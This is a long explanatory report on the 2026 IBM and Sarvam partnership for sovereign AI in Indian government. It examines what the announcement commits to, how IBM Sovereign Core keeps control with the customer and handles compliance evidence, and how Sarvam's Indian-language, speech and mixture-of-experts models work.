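# The IBM and Sarvam partnership on sovereign AI for Indian government

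## What IBM and Sarvam announced

On July 31, 2026, IBM and the Indian AI company Sarvam announced in Bengaluru that they would collaborate on sovereign AI for India's central and state governments, public sector organisations and regulated enterprises. Regulated enterprises are companies whose regulators supervise their use of data and technology, such as banks, insurers and telecom operators. IBM contributes Sovereign Core, a software platform for running applications and AI under the customer's control, and Sarvam contributes AI models for text and speech in Indian languages. In the companies' main example, someone phones a government service and claims a benefit or gets a complaint resolved in their own language.

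Sovereign AI, broadly, is AI that a country or organisation can run and govern without needing an outside party's permission. People disagree about how much of it has to be domestic, and the two partners emphasise different things. When IBM (2026) put Sovereign Core on general sale in May, it defined digital sovereignty as four kinds of control: over how a computing environment operates, over data, over technology (meaning open, modular software that does not tie the customer to one vendor), and over where AI models run and how the customer governs their use. An Indian ministry could have all four while using an American company's software. Sarvam's pitch relies much more on the fact that an Indian company built its models in India.

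A few technical terms help explain the announcement. Sovereign Core includes a control plane, the part of a computing platform from which staff manage machines, users, permissions and software. IBM's selling point is that the customer operates the control plane. Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. Training happens earlier, takes much more computing power, and sets the model's internal numerical values. A developer trains a model "from scratch" when it starts from randomly set values instead of adapting another developer's finished model. A model has open weights if others can download its learned values and run it themselves, which may or may not be true of a model trained from scratch.

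### The two companies

IBM sells AI, consulting and software for "hybrid cloud", the mix of owned and rented data centres that most large organisations use. It has clients in more than 175 countries. Its subsidiary Red Hat makes OpenShift, one of the products Sovereign Core is built on. In India, IBM has a software laboratory and a consulting centre in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, and in August 2026 it opened another consulting centre in Visakhapatnam.

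Sarvam is a start-up with supporters in government, and it evidently does not need IBM to win work from the Indian state. In February 2026 the state's Press Information Bureau published a profile that credited the company with tackling barriers to multilingual communication and dependence on foreign AI infrastructure, and relayed praise from the Union minister Amit Shah. In June the IT services company HCLTech backed it with $150 million, according to Business Today's *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam* (2026). In October, three months after the IBM announcement, Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the Defence Ministry to build and deploy AI applications for operations, training and decision support in the armed forces, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

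### The commitments

The central promise in the July release is that the companies "will work together to demonstrate and pilot" technology for uses relevant to governments and regulated companies (IBM, 2026). A demonstration shows that something can work, and a pilot is a limited trial. Both come before production, when people rely on the live service, and the companies promise only to help customers reach that stage.

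IBM and Sarvam list four means: innovation pilots, solution accelerators, technical advice and knowledge sharing. The pilots are trials. "Solution accelerators" is a trade term for reusable starting kits, typically templates, sample code and ready-made connections to common systems, which save each new customer from building everything again. The companies don't describe any particular accelerator. Technical advice and knowledge sharing are services that people perform, and the terms could cover anything from an afternoon workshop to a team of engineers working inside a department for a year. The companies give no quantities for any of the four.

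The release gives four examples of uses: citizen services, grievance redressal (the Indian administrative term for handling complaints), document processing and administrative workflows (the routing of files, requests and approvals). It gives detail only on the first two, in a quotation from Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar that includes the phone call example. The companies also claim that all this "ensures accelerated delivery" of multilingual, voice-enabled services at scale. No pilot can ensure that, so the claim is best read as what they hope for.

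The last commitment is the IBM GovTech AI Innovation Center in Lucknow, a joint hub for incubation and demonstration. Departments and companies will be able to see the technology there and work through the technical, operational and governance requirements of moving a pilot into production.

Much of this existed before July 31. IBM inaugurated the Lucknow centre on February 22, with Uttar Pradesh's chief minister present, and signed two memorandums of understanding with the state government the same day (IBM, 2026). Sovereign Core had been on sale since May 5, and Sarvam already had models. The new part is the commitment to put Sarvam's models on IBM's platform and show the result to Indian officials.

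Combining the two products may require less new engineering than the announcement suggests. Priya Srinivasan, a general manager at IBM Software, explains in an IBM product article that Sovereign Core accepts models supplied by the customer as well as those that come with it. A department could in principle have tried to install a Sarvam model without any partnership, either by downloading open weights or by licensing the model from the company. A partnership can add testing, support, and an agreement between the two vendors to resolve problems when their products don't work together.

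It is hard to tell how far that work had gone by July. The release refers to a "combined offering" in the present tense, as if it were already available, but gives no product name or version. In May, IBM had named eleven companies whose software and hardware are in Sovereign Core's catalogue. One was the French model developer Mistral, which described itself as the first model provider to certify its models for the platform. Sarvam was not on that list, and the July announcement does not mention certification.

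### What the companies left out

IBM and Sarvam's release omits details a procurement officer would need. The companies gave no price or contract value, named no customer, and set no start or end date for a first pilot. They also did not say whether either partner may make the same arrangement with a competitor.

The companies also did not name the Sarvam models on offer. The release mentions "reasoning models and India-first language and voice AI trained from scratch in India", but the wording leaves it unclear whether the reasoning models were also trained from scratch in India. A buyer needs the names because a model's size largely determines how much hardware it needs, its licence determines who may run and modify it, and any test result applies only to the version tested.

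Such details can be public. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* reported that the state's resolution approving Sarvam's AI workspace, Indus, for its own departments gave the number of users, around 2,500, and a two-year outlay of ₹11.26 crore (₹112.6 million). But Maharashtra was making a purchase, while IBM and Sarvam were announcing that they intended to find and serve customers, so some of the missing details may not have been settled yet.

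Press coverage on the day added little. The news agency IANS (2026) restated the release. Entrepreneur India's *IBM and Sarvam Partner to Develop Sovereign AI Solutions* (2026) said the companies would "jointly develop and pilot" technology, whereas IBM's wording was "demonstrate and pilot". Developing a product together would be a larger undertaking than showing two existing ones side by side. The word "develop" probably came from a looser statement in the release that the collaboration should "advance the development and adoption" of sovereign AI.

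No pilot was named in the following months either. IBM's *Announcements* page lists Indian press releases up to November 23, 2026, and no headline or summary after July 31 mentions Sarvam. The page does list other Indian projects. In May IBM and the Indian data-centre company Yotta had set out plans for a platform on which organisations could run AI agents, and on September 29 they announced that such a platform was generally available. On October 13 IBM announced a partnership with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) to support start-ups, along with something called Bharat Core, according to Hindustan Times' *IBM partners with MeitY to boost India’s deep-tech startups* (2026). Sarvam's absence from the later releases is weak evidence that there was no pilot, because departments often try software without publicity and four months is a short time in public procurement.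 Still, both companies would want to publicise a signed government customer.

Other documents partly answer only one of the questions the announcement leaves open, which is whether the partnership is exclusive. IBM (2025) had already announced a similar collaboration with BharatGen, another Indian developer of language models, in September 2025. In February 2026, IBM (2026) joined BharatGen and the cloud company NxtGen in a project for the government of Andhra Pradesh, with BharatGen supplying the models. Sarvam runs a partner programme, Sarvam Circle, that includes the consultancy Thoughtworks. Both companies therefore have other partners, though their agreement could still include a narrower exclusive term covering a single product or type of customer.

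### Two accounts of the same deal

IBM and Sarvam each published a description of the partnership. Both list the same kinds of customer, the same uses and the same hub in Lucknow, but the wording differs slightly.

| | IBM's release | Sarvam's partnership page |
|---|---|---|
| What IBM contributes | "sovereign-by-design software" | "sovereign core infrastructure" and "sovereign compute" |
| Origin of Sarvam's models | "trained from scratch in India" | "built in India" |
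| Status of the uses | The companies "will power" them | The partnership "powers" them |
| What Kumar says governments get from IBM | "an AI-ready technology foundation they control" | "infrastructure they control" |
| IBM's spokesman | Sriram Raghavan | Sriram Raghuraman |

The surname is almost certainly a slip on Sarvam's side. IBM's release gives Raghavan in both the text and the caption to a photograph of the event, and IANS uses the same name. The quotations under the two surnames also differ. In IBM's version, the executive argues that sovereign AI is about control over how an organisation governs, deploys and operates AI. He calls Sovereign Core a "platform and middleware foundation", middleware being software that sits between applications and the systems beneath them. In Sarvam's version, he talks about moving from experimentation to production. Companies often prepare more than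 one quotation for an executive, so the difference isn't evidence of anything improper, but the misspelt surname suggests that nobody at IBM checked Sarvam's page closely.

"Built in India" is a looser claim than "trained from scratch in India", because it could also fairly describe a foreign company's finished model that an Indian team adapted in Bengaluru. The present tense of "powers" would make a casual reader think that services are already running, but in the release the companies promise demonstrations and trials.

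The difference between software and compute could cost a buyer money. Compute means processing capacity, which comes from servers and, for large AI models, usually the specialised chips known as GPUs. IBM does not present Sovereign Core as a source of compute. Srinivasan's article describes a platform designed to run on "customer-provided infrastructure across compute, storage and network layers". Fierce Network's *IBM drills down to the core of the sovereign AI problem* makes the same point more plainly: "Generally, anything that Red Hat runs on, this runs on."

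Sarvam's use of "infrastructure" can be read charitably as including the software layer on which applications run. Its partner programme places a quotation about Sovereign Core under the heading "OEM" (original equipment manufacturer) and describes that group as supplying "infrastructure, middleware, and platform capabilities". "Sovereign compute" is harder to explain in this way. IBM sells servers and cloud capacity and could provide them under a separate contract, but its release does not commit it to doing so.

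A government department that licenses Sovereign Core from IBM and a set of models from Sarvam still needs servers, storage, a network, a secure building with enough power, and people to maintain the equipment. It may already own suitable machines. If not, it can buy them, which means another tender and perhaps a wait for GPUs, or rent them from an Indian cloud company. IBM and Yotta said in May that they intended to bring Sovereign Core to Yotta's Shakti Cloud. In each case, the total cost will be higher than the two companies' quotation for software, and the contract has to specify who adds capacity when callers start waiting.

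The choice of machines also affects the buyer's sovereignty. Sarvam promises on its page that government and enterprise data "stays within infrastructure they control". A department with its own data centre already has physical control, but one that rents machines has to secure it in its contract with the cloud company, including who may enter the building, who may touch the servers, and what happens to the data when the lease ends.

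## How IBM Sovereign Core keeps control with the customer

When a ministry rents space on an ordinary commercial cloud, the provider runs the control plane, the software that decides which machine the ministry gets when it asks for a server or a database. The provider's engineers, who sometimes work from another country, can change the control plane, suspend an account or, depending on the service, see what a customer has stored. Red Hat, which sells an alternative, complains that public clouds make customers rely on attestations (signed statements that the provider follows the rules) instead of technical controls they can enforce.

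With Sovereign Core, a department's own staff run the control plane on machines the department chooses, inside what IBM calls the sovereign boundary. In a January 2026 article, IBM defined the boundary as the perimeter within which one jurisdiction fully controls data, AI and platform operations, "without reliance on external control planes or foreign legal authority". Software can remove the external control plane, but it can't do much about foreign legal authority, because IBM is an American company wherever the servers are.

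IBM's definition of digital sovereignty includes control over operations, data, technology and where AI models run. The customer-run control plane directly supports control over operations and where models run. Control over data covers data "at rest, in use, and in motion", meaning on a disk, in a processor and on a network. Encrypting disks and network traffic is routine. Protecting data in use is harder because a program normally has to decrypt information to work on it, and the protection depends partly on the hardware. Intel, one of IBM's partners, offers a processor feature called TDX for this purpose. Control over technology depends as much on licences and open standards as on what the software does.

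### From the servers up

Sovereign Core runs on the customer's servers, storage and network, and uses several Red Hat products. Red Hat Enterprise Linux is the operating system. OpenShift runs programs in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs, isolated from other containers. OpenShift is a commercial version of Kubernetes, the open-source system that assigns containers to machines and replaces any container that fails. An add-on, OpenShift Virtualization, runs virtual machines for older software designed to have a whole computer to itself. Ansible automates the set-up, so an administrator can describe a configuration once and apply it to a hundred servers.

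Red Hat AI serves the models, which means it loads their learned values into a processor's memory and answers requests as they arrive. Red Hat names two open-source programs for this: vLLM, which lets one set of GPUs answer many requests efficiently, and llm-d, which spreads the work across machines.

IBM adds a portal, tools that automate routine operations, a compliance centre and a software catalogue. According to Cloud Native Now's *IBM Adds Sovereign Core Platform Based on Red Hat OpenShift*, the management console came from HashiCorp, an infrastructure software company that IBM owns, and the identity system is IBM Verify. Much of Sovereign Core therefore consists of products that IBM and its subsidiaries already sold. IBM makes them install and work as one system. A buyer could assemble something similar, but would have to integrate the products and keep them working together through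 every upgrade.

Users order services from the catalogue. IBM's technical documentation covers container clusters, virtual machines, AI inference, AI agents and databases, and explains how customers can add their own services. In mid-2026 the documentation still labelled the database service a technology preview, a label vendors give to features they don't yet recommend for live use. A grievance system needs a database from its first day, so a department would probably have to supply its own, perhaps from MongoDB, one of IBM's catalogue partners.

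### Installing a model, step by step

Suppose a state's IT department runs Sovereign Core in its own data centre, and the grievance office wants a language model to sort complaints. The documentation for version 1.1.0, which IBM was still revising in early July, has instructions for each operation involved.

An administrator, whom IBM calls the system owner, first logs in to the portal with either a password and a second factor or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key stored on a phone or a hardware token. The identity service that checks the login runs inside the boundary, so no outside company can use it to lock the administrator out or create its own account. The login record stays inside too. The department can also connect Sovereign Core to its existing staff directory, but if that directory is a foreign cloud service, some control over who can log in moves back outside the boundary.

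The system owner then gives the grievance office a tenant, which is a walled-off share of the platform with its own users and limits. Several offices can share the same hardware this way, and Red Hat describes quotas, metering and "chargeback" (billing each office for what it used). The system owner also sets up a private area for the tenant in Quay, Red Hat's store for the packaged files from which containers start. Encryption keys also stay inside the boundary, and the documentation covers Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing keys and passwords. The grievance office still has to trust the state's IT department, much as it would have had to trust a cloud provider, and it needs its own assurance that the system owner can't read its files.

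Next the office needs processors. Under Red Hat's instructions for running its inference server on OpenShift, the administrator installs one program that detects which machines contain AI chips and another, from Nvidia or AMD, that lets the cluster use them. Sovereign Core has templates for assigning processors, and an administrator can also split a GPU so that small models share it. IBM's Sachin Prasad told SiliconANGLE (2026) in January that the platform would monitor changes and log them for auditing. An auditor should therefore be able to see, from records the state holds, who assigned the office its processors.

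The office could estimate how many chips a model needs by using IBM's rule of thumb for watsonx.ai, another IBM product. Under this rule, the GPU memory needed in gigabytes is three times the number of parameters (the model's learned values) in billions, plus one gigabyte for every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) the model can consider at once. A model with 12 billion parameters needs about 36 gigabytes, and one with 100 billion needs about 300, which is more than two 141-gigabyte chips can hold. Sovereign Core's exact requirements may differ, but a large model will not fit on a small server.

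Once processors are assigned, the tenant's administrator orders the AI inference service from the catalogue and selects a model. If the model isn't in the catalogue, as Sarvam's probably weren't at the May launch, staff have to bring in its files themselves. Isolation makes this harder. Red Hat's standard instructions are written for a cluster with "full access to the internet", whereas IBM describes Sovereign Core as air-gapped, meaning it can run cut off from outside networks. Operators of such sites generally keep a mirror, a local copy of the vendor's software store that staff update from approved downloads.

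Finally, the administrator creates an API key, a kind of password for programs, and gives it to the team that runs the complaints application. The application sends each complaint to the model over an encrypted connection and receives an answer. IBM says "controlled gateways" on this path limit which models, tools and information sources an application may use. Neither the complaint nor the answer has to leave the boundary.

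The platform keeps a record of the exchange. IBM will monitor "AI reasoning, AI inferencing and the tokens going in and out", Prasad told SiliconANGLE. If a department stores the text of those tokens, its logs will contain names, illnesses and accusations against officials. Keeping the logs inside the boundary protects them from outsiders, but the department still has to decide which of its own staff may read them and when to delete them.

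IBM has become a little more careful about how it describes local processing. In January it wrote that AI applications "run locally, without exporting data or telemetry to external providers". In its article on the general release, it wrote that processing "can be directed to occur locally", which makes local processing the customer's choice. If an administrator lets an application call a model hosted abroad, the application could presumably still send a complaint there.

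### Which outside powers remain

The table compares a typical cloud, where the provider runs the control plane, with Sovereign Core running on a department's own machines. Cloud contracts vary, and some providers let customers hold their own encryption keys.

| Power | Provider-run cloud | Sovereign Core, run by the department |
|---|---|---|
| Create or block an administrator's account | Provider and customer | Department |
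| Hold encryption keys | Often the provider | Department |
| Keep the operating logs | Provider, with a partial view for the customer | Department |
| Suspend the service remotely | Provider | No outside operator |
| Write security updates | Provider | IBM, Red Hat and other suppliers |
| Decide when to install updates | Usually the provider | Department |
| Grant the right to use the software | Provider | IBM and Red Hat |
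| Repair faults that local staff can't | Provider | IBM, Red Hat or a trained partner |

The first four rows show why a department would buy Sovereign Core. IBM employees have no accounts on the system unless the department creates them, and IBM doesn't operate a switch that turns the system off. A rented cloud offers equivalent control only if the provider agrees to give up its own access.

The bottom half of the table is less favourable. A customer needs an entitlement key from IBM and another from Red Hat before installing the platform. These keys show that the customer has paid and typically unlock downloads. IBM doesn't explain on its product pages what happens to a running installation if the customer's right to use it lapses. The customer may only lose access to new versions, as is common with enterprise software, but a ministry should have this settled in its contract before citizens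 depend on the service.

A department can refuse all updates and keep complete control of its system, but the system will become easier to attack each month. If it accepts updates, it is trusting code that IBM and Red Hat wrote. Its staff can test an update before installing it, but few government departments could examine all the code in a platform this large.

Red Hat also promises European customers round-the-clock support solely from engineers who are authorised to work in the European Union and who operate within its 27 member states. It refers more generally to vetted regional experts, but gives this level of detail only for Europe. When Red Hat promoted its sovereign products in May, it quoted an Indian partner who praised OpenShift for giving India technological independence. That praise was for the software, and it doesn't establish where the engineers supporting Indian customers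 would be located.

A department that can't hire enough engineers may let a local service provider operate Sovereign Core for it. IBM designed the product with this in mind, and Fierce Network lists telecom companies and managed service providers among the intended users. But the provider's staff, rather than the department's, then hold the administrator accounts, which changes the top half of the table. Who holds those accounts would also be a question if a department used the platform on Yotta's cloud. An Indian operator is at least subject to Indian law, and the department can change operators more easily if it owns the machines.

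### How the compliance evidence works

A department needs to be able to show auditors that it has control, so Sovereign Core comes with a library of compliance frameworks, which are sets of requirements from laws, regulators and standards bodies. IBM's *Continuous compliance evidence* puts the number of frameworks at more than 160, while a later IBM page, *Continuous compliance*, puts it at more than 200.

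A computer can't check a requirement as vague as "take appropriate measures to protect personal data", so IBM's software links it to specific rules called controls, such as one requiring the department to encrypt stored files. Many frameworks have similar requirements, so one control can serve several of them, and staff don't have to gather the same evidence for each audit. The platform checks the technical controls automatically and saves the results inside the boundary.

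The documentation covers some well-established checks, including scans of OpenShift and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 against benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes lists of safe settings. OpenSCAP, an open-source scanner, compares a machine's settings with the list. Customers can also import scans for known software vulnerabilities, track digital certificates and keep an inventory of the components in each application. Some topics in the documentation use the name "ConcertDef", so the compliance centre is probably based on IBM Concert, an existing product that collects scan results and combines scores from different environments.

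Drift occurs when a system stops matching its policy. Suppose the policy forbids remote login as "root", the Linux account with unlimited powers. A contractor enables root login one night to fix a fault and forgets to disable it. The next scan compares the setting with the policy and records a failure. Staff see the failure in the compliance centre and correct the setting, and the following scan records a pass. The change log should help them find out who changed the setting. Even with "continuous" monitoring, how quickly staff notice drift depends on how often the scan runs and whether somebody is looking at the results.

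A passing check shows that a particular setting had the right value at the time of the scan. It doesn't show that the rule was adequate or that IBM linked it to the right clause of the law. The checks also don't cover the parts of compliance that depend on people, such as whether an official had a good reason to open someone's file. The compliance centre could show every check as passing even when a language model on a correctly configured server gives a wrong answer to a widow's question about her pension.

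IBM's claims about proving compliance have become more modest, which improves them. In January it promised "regulator-ready proof on demand, without manual, audit-driven processes". It now describes automated monitoring together with "user-reviewed evidence and attestations", which give "reasonable assurance". Red Hat had complained about attestations in public clouds. They are unavoidable for anything a scanner can't measure, but with Sovereign Core the customer's own staff sign them.

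The auditor has a problem because the organisation being audited produces and stores the evidence and controls the machines it came from. An administrator with enough access might narrow a scan or remove an unfavourable result. Red Hat says that Sovereign Core uses cryptography to verify attestations and the origin of evidence, which should make later tampering easier to detect. But this wouldn't reveal that someone had left a server out of the scan, so a careful auditor would still inspect some machines chosen at random.

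IBM's *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026), published in November, found that 82% of respondents were confident they could prove sovereign control, but only 26% could meet the strongest standard of proof. IBM (2026) called this an "overconfidence gap" in the accompanying press release. In the same survey, 94% of enterprises had faced at least one sovereignty challenge in the previous three years, and 81% of those had needed to produce formal evidence of control, or about three quarters of the whole sample. IBM defined the standard of proof and sells a product for meeting it, so the 26% is weak evidence of how well organisations are doing. The share that had to produce formal evidence is a more useful sign of how much organisations need it, because it concerns something that happened to them.

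### Are any of the frameworks Indian?

IBM's compliance pages do not name an Indian framework. Most of the frameworks that IBM and Red Hat name are European: the General Data Protection Regulation, the NIS2 cybersecurity rules, the EU AI Act and DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial companies. They also name SOC 2 and NIST, which are American, and ISO 27001, an international information security standard that Indian organisations also use. IBM mentions "regional sovereignty requirements" without listing them. Its library of more than 200 frameworks may well include Indian ones, and a buyer should ask for the full list.

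The closest thing to an Indian framework in IBM's launch material is a statement by Deloitte's Vinay Prabhakar in the May release. He said the consultancy would use Sovereign Core to help clients with "India's DPDP requirements", meaning those of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Prabhakar was promising consulting work, and his statement doesn't establish that Sovereign Core includes a ready-made template for the Act.

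Customers can create their own compliance profiles, so they could still use the product if it lacked an Indian template. But someone would have to read the Indian rules, decide which existing controls satisfy them and write new checks for the rest. If each state paid a consultant to do this separately, the cost would add up quickly. IBM and Sarvam could save their customers much of this cost by preparing one Indian profile as part of the partnership, though they haven't said they will.

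### Release history and the open-source promise

IBM announced Sovereign Core on January 15, 2026, with a technical preview planned for February and general release targeted for mid-2026. The product went on general sale on May 5. Prasad told SiliconANGLE that IBM started with European service providers to gather feedback but did not intend to limit sales to them. Sovereign Core had been on general sale for less than three months when the Sarvam partnership was announced.

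IBM advertises that customers can deploy the software "in one day" and on "any infrastructure". The one-day figure can only refer to the installation itself. The documentation includes a checklist of prerequisites, a tool to run before installing, and instructions for setting up storage, network names and certificates. A department may need weeks for this preparation. "Any infrastructure" can't be literally true for AI, because large models need so much memory. The sales pages don't give a minimum number of servers or amount of storage, so a buyer would need to get these from the prerequisites in the documentation.

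Sovereign Core has an "open-source foundation" because it is built on Red Hat products, which Red Hat develops from software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. The parts IBM added, such as the portal and the compliance centre, need not be open, but IBM has committed in a Statement of Direction to making core components of the platform open source as well. Indian engineers could inspect the open parts, and another company could legally maintain them if IBM stopped supplying the product.

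There is little progress to report. In April, before the general release, IBM described its *SovereignCore* repository on the code-sharing site GitHub as containing samples, runbooks and playbooks for customers. The repository had a single recorded change and no software releases. IBM may have published more since. According to IBM's *Sovereign Core Catalog*, customers can view and scan all the catalogue's offerings in a repository. That helps with security reviews, but viewing access alone doesn't permit customers to modify and redistribute the code. IBM's current product page refers readers to the Statement of Direction for its commitments and doesn't announce any newly opened components.

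Pipeline's reprint of IBM's January announcement includes the standard notice that IBM's plans "are subject to change or withdrawal without notice", and that customers should not rely on information about future products when deciding what to buy. A procurement officer should therefore give IBM's open-source plan no value unless the contract specifies the components, a licence and a date.

### Customers, tests and outside opinion

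IBM has not publicly named an organisation that runs a live service on Sovereign Core. The companies it quoted at the May release supply parts, offer models, host the platform or advise on it. A. S. Rajgopal, chief executive of one of these companies, the Indian cloud provider NxtGen, called the collaboration a way to bring compliant cloud services to India. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific quoted the European service providers Cegeka and Computacenter. Computacenter said the product would spare it "months piecing together disparate components". Computacenter does this kind of work, so its view is informed, but it also expects to make money from Sovereign Core.

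No one appears to have published an independent test of how well the platform separates tenants, how it performs under load or whether its compliance reports are accurate. This is common for enterprise software in its first year, but it means an Indian pilot would have to do some basic testing. The simplest test is to disconnect the installation from the internet for a week and record everything that stops working.

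Industry analysts have been mildly favourable. Rick Villars told CIO Dive that IBM's approach lets companies "bring some of that consistency back" to their computing, and said the lack of consistency was a significant barrier to large AI projects. He was judging the announced design, before customers had much experience with it. ITPro's *IBM Sovereign Core targets AI and cloud data residency gains* includes praise from another analyst, Sanjeev Mohan, but his comments came from IBM's own announcement, and companies choose favourable comments for their announcements.

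Red Hat quotes a forecast from the research firm Gartner that more than 75% of enterprises will have a digital sovereignty strategy by 2030. SiliconANGLE's *IBM Sovereign Core aims to put AI control back* (2026), from IBM's annual Think conference, gives the same percentage and year but only for enterprises outside the United States. Both versions are forecasts of demand that apply equally to IBM's competitors.

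BTW Media's *IBM launches Sovereign Core software to help organisations enforce digital sovereignty* was the most sceptical coverage. It questioned whether one product could satisfy regulators with different rules, and whether customers could demonstrate any benefits beyond keeping data in the country. For India, the first doubt is more pressing, at least until IBM shows which Indian rules its software can check.

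## Sarvam's language, speech and document models

IBM and Sarvam have not named the models they plan to run on Sovereign Core. A phone service like the one in their announcement would normally use one model to turn the caller's speech into text, another to work out a reply and a third to speak it. Sarvam makes all three kinds, as well as models for translation and for reading documents. It also replaces its models quickly, and the reasoning model it offered on the day of the announcement was out of date by the end of November.

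### The current family

Sarvam launched its two main language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on February 18, 2026, according to Padmanabhan in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). The numbers are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The company released the weights on March 6, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*. Both are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. On November 22 Sarvam upgraded the larger model to a version it calls Sarvam-105B-1711.

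| Model | Job | Parameters | Indian languages | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | Conversation and reasoning | 32 billion | Mainly 10 | Apache 2.0 | March 2026 |
| Sarvam 105B | Harder reasoning, use of software tools | 106 billion | Mainly 10 | Apache 2.0 | March 2026; 1711 version in November |
| Saaras V4 | Speech to text | 3 billion, plus an audio encoder | 22 | Commercial | July 2026 |
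| Bulbul V4 Flash | Text to speech | Undisclosed | 10 | Commercial | By November 2026 |
| Sarvam Vision 1.5 | Document reading | 3 billion in the first version | 22 or more | Commercial | July 2026; first version in February |
| Sarvam-Translate | Translation | 4 billion | 22 | Google's Gemma terms apply | 2025 |

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially, without paying Sarvam AI. This mattered in July, when the company made 105B its only supported chat model and told customers using 30B through its online service to migrate. A department with its own copy of 30B could keep using it. In December, Sarvam AI still had 30B on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository of models and datasets.

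A department that wants to run the speech and document models itself needs an agreement with Sarvam. In August, Sarvam began letting customers run Saaras V3, Bulbul V3 and Sarvam Vision in their own Amazon cloud accounts (Sarvam AI, 2026). For Sovereign Core, Sarvam would have to package the models for the department's own machines. It has a similar project with UIDAI, which issues India's Aadhaar identity numbers and is to host a custom Sarvam system on its own premises, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026).

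Some newer models could also be useful to a government office. Prism, which Sarvam made from 105B and launched in November, chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability, so it could route complaints to the right department. It responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. On July 30, the day before the IBM announcement, Sarvam introduced a platform for organisations that want to adapt models themselves, with new language models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) gave August as the start of the platform's private preview. The "reasoning models" in IBM's release are most likely 30B and 105B.

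Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans a model about ten times the size of 105B. When Sarvam released the 1711 version, it promised new vision, speech and small-device models within two weeks, according to Faisal in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026).

### Why Indian languages are hard for language models

India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages, written in 12 scripts. Language models learn mostly from web text, where English is far more common than any of them. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but only a modest share of the web. Santali and Bodo have much less text than Hindi, and more computing power can't make up for the shortage.

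People also mix languages and scripts within a sentence. Sarvam AI's documentation page *Saaras* uses the example of someone giving a phone number. A formal transcript would begin मेरा फोन नंबर है. In a text message, many people would type "mera phone number hai" in Latin letters. A third version, मेरा phone number है, puts only the two English words in Latin letters. All three mean "my phone number is", and a model has to treat them as the same.

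Another difficulty comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of pieces, usually the sequences that occur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary will contain whole English words but only fragments of Hindi ones. A tokenizer commonly splits text that matches none of its pieces into bytes, the units in which computers store text. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

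The table gives token counts for Sarvam's example, without the digits, in the best case and the worst.

| Sentence | One token per word | One token per byte |
|---|---|---|
| My phone number is | 4 | 18 |
| mera phone number hai | 4 | 21 |
| मेरा phone number है | 4 | 32 |
| मेरा फोन नंबर है | 4 | 42 |

Most tokenizers split the English sentence into four tokens, because all four words are common enough to have their own. They split the Hindi sentence into anywhere from 4 to 42 tokens, depending on how much Hindi the developers put in the sample. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility, and for the Hindi sentence it ranges from 1 to 10.5.

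High fertility makes a service slower because a model produces its answer one token at a time. At the same speed, an answer with three times as many tokens takes three times as long, and a caller hears silence during the extra wait. High fertility also makes the service more expensive, because suppliers charge by the token, and it reduces how much text the model can consider at once. Sarvam 105B's limit is 128,000 tokens, which is about 64,000 words at a fertility of 2 but 32,000 at a fertility of 4.

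Sarvam made its own tokenizer for all 22 languages. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that it has lower fertility than other open-source tokenizers, with the largest gains in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Sarvam also claims that Sarvam 30B generates three to six times as much text per chip as a comparable Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and up to ten times as much in Indian languages when the tokenizer's gains are included. These are Sarvam's own measurements, but the tokenizer is public, so a department could check the fertility figures on a few hundred of its own letters in an afternoon.

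Sarvam's tokenizer covers 22 languages, but the model isn't necessarily good at all of them. Sarvam devoted a large part of its multilingual training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and its product page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists those ten and English as the model's supported languages.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Sarvam 30B and 105B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, whereas a conventional language model uses all of them. *Sarvam 105b*, a guide to running the model from the cloud company Vultr, gives the details for the larger one.

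A token passes through the model's 32 layers in order as a list of 4,096 numbers. In a typical layer, a small network called a router scores 128 "experts", which are blocks of parameters that can each transform the list. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, as does a ninth that handles every token. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts that scored higher, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

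The experts develop their specialisms during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as Tamil or arithmetic. If the router sends nearly everything to a few experts, the others can be left untrained. Sarvam says it kept the load even by scoring each expert separately, instead of making the scores add up to a fixed total, and by adding a correction that encourages more even use.

Sarvam 105B uses about 10.3 billion parameters for each token, roughly a tenth of its total. It therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. It still needs as much memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded. The next token may go to different experts, and fetching them from a disk each time would be far too slow.

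The model's 105 billion values take up 210 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 105 gigabytes at 8 bits. Sarvam publishes an 8-bit version, *sarvam 105b fp8*. The AIKosh listing for Sarvam 30B supports this calculation, since 30 billion 16-bit values should take 60 gigabytes and the listed file is 59.92 gigabytes.

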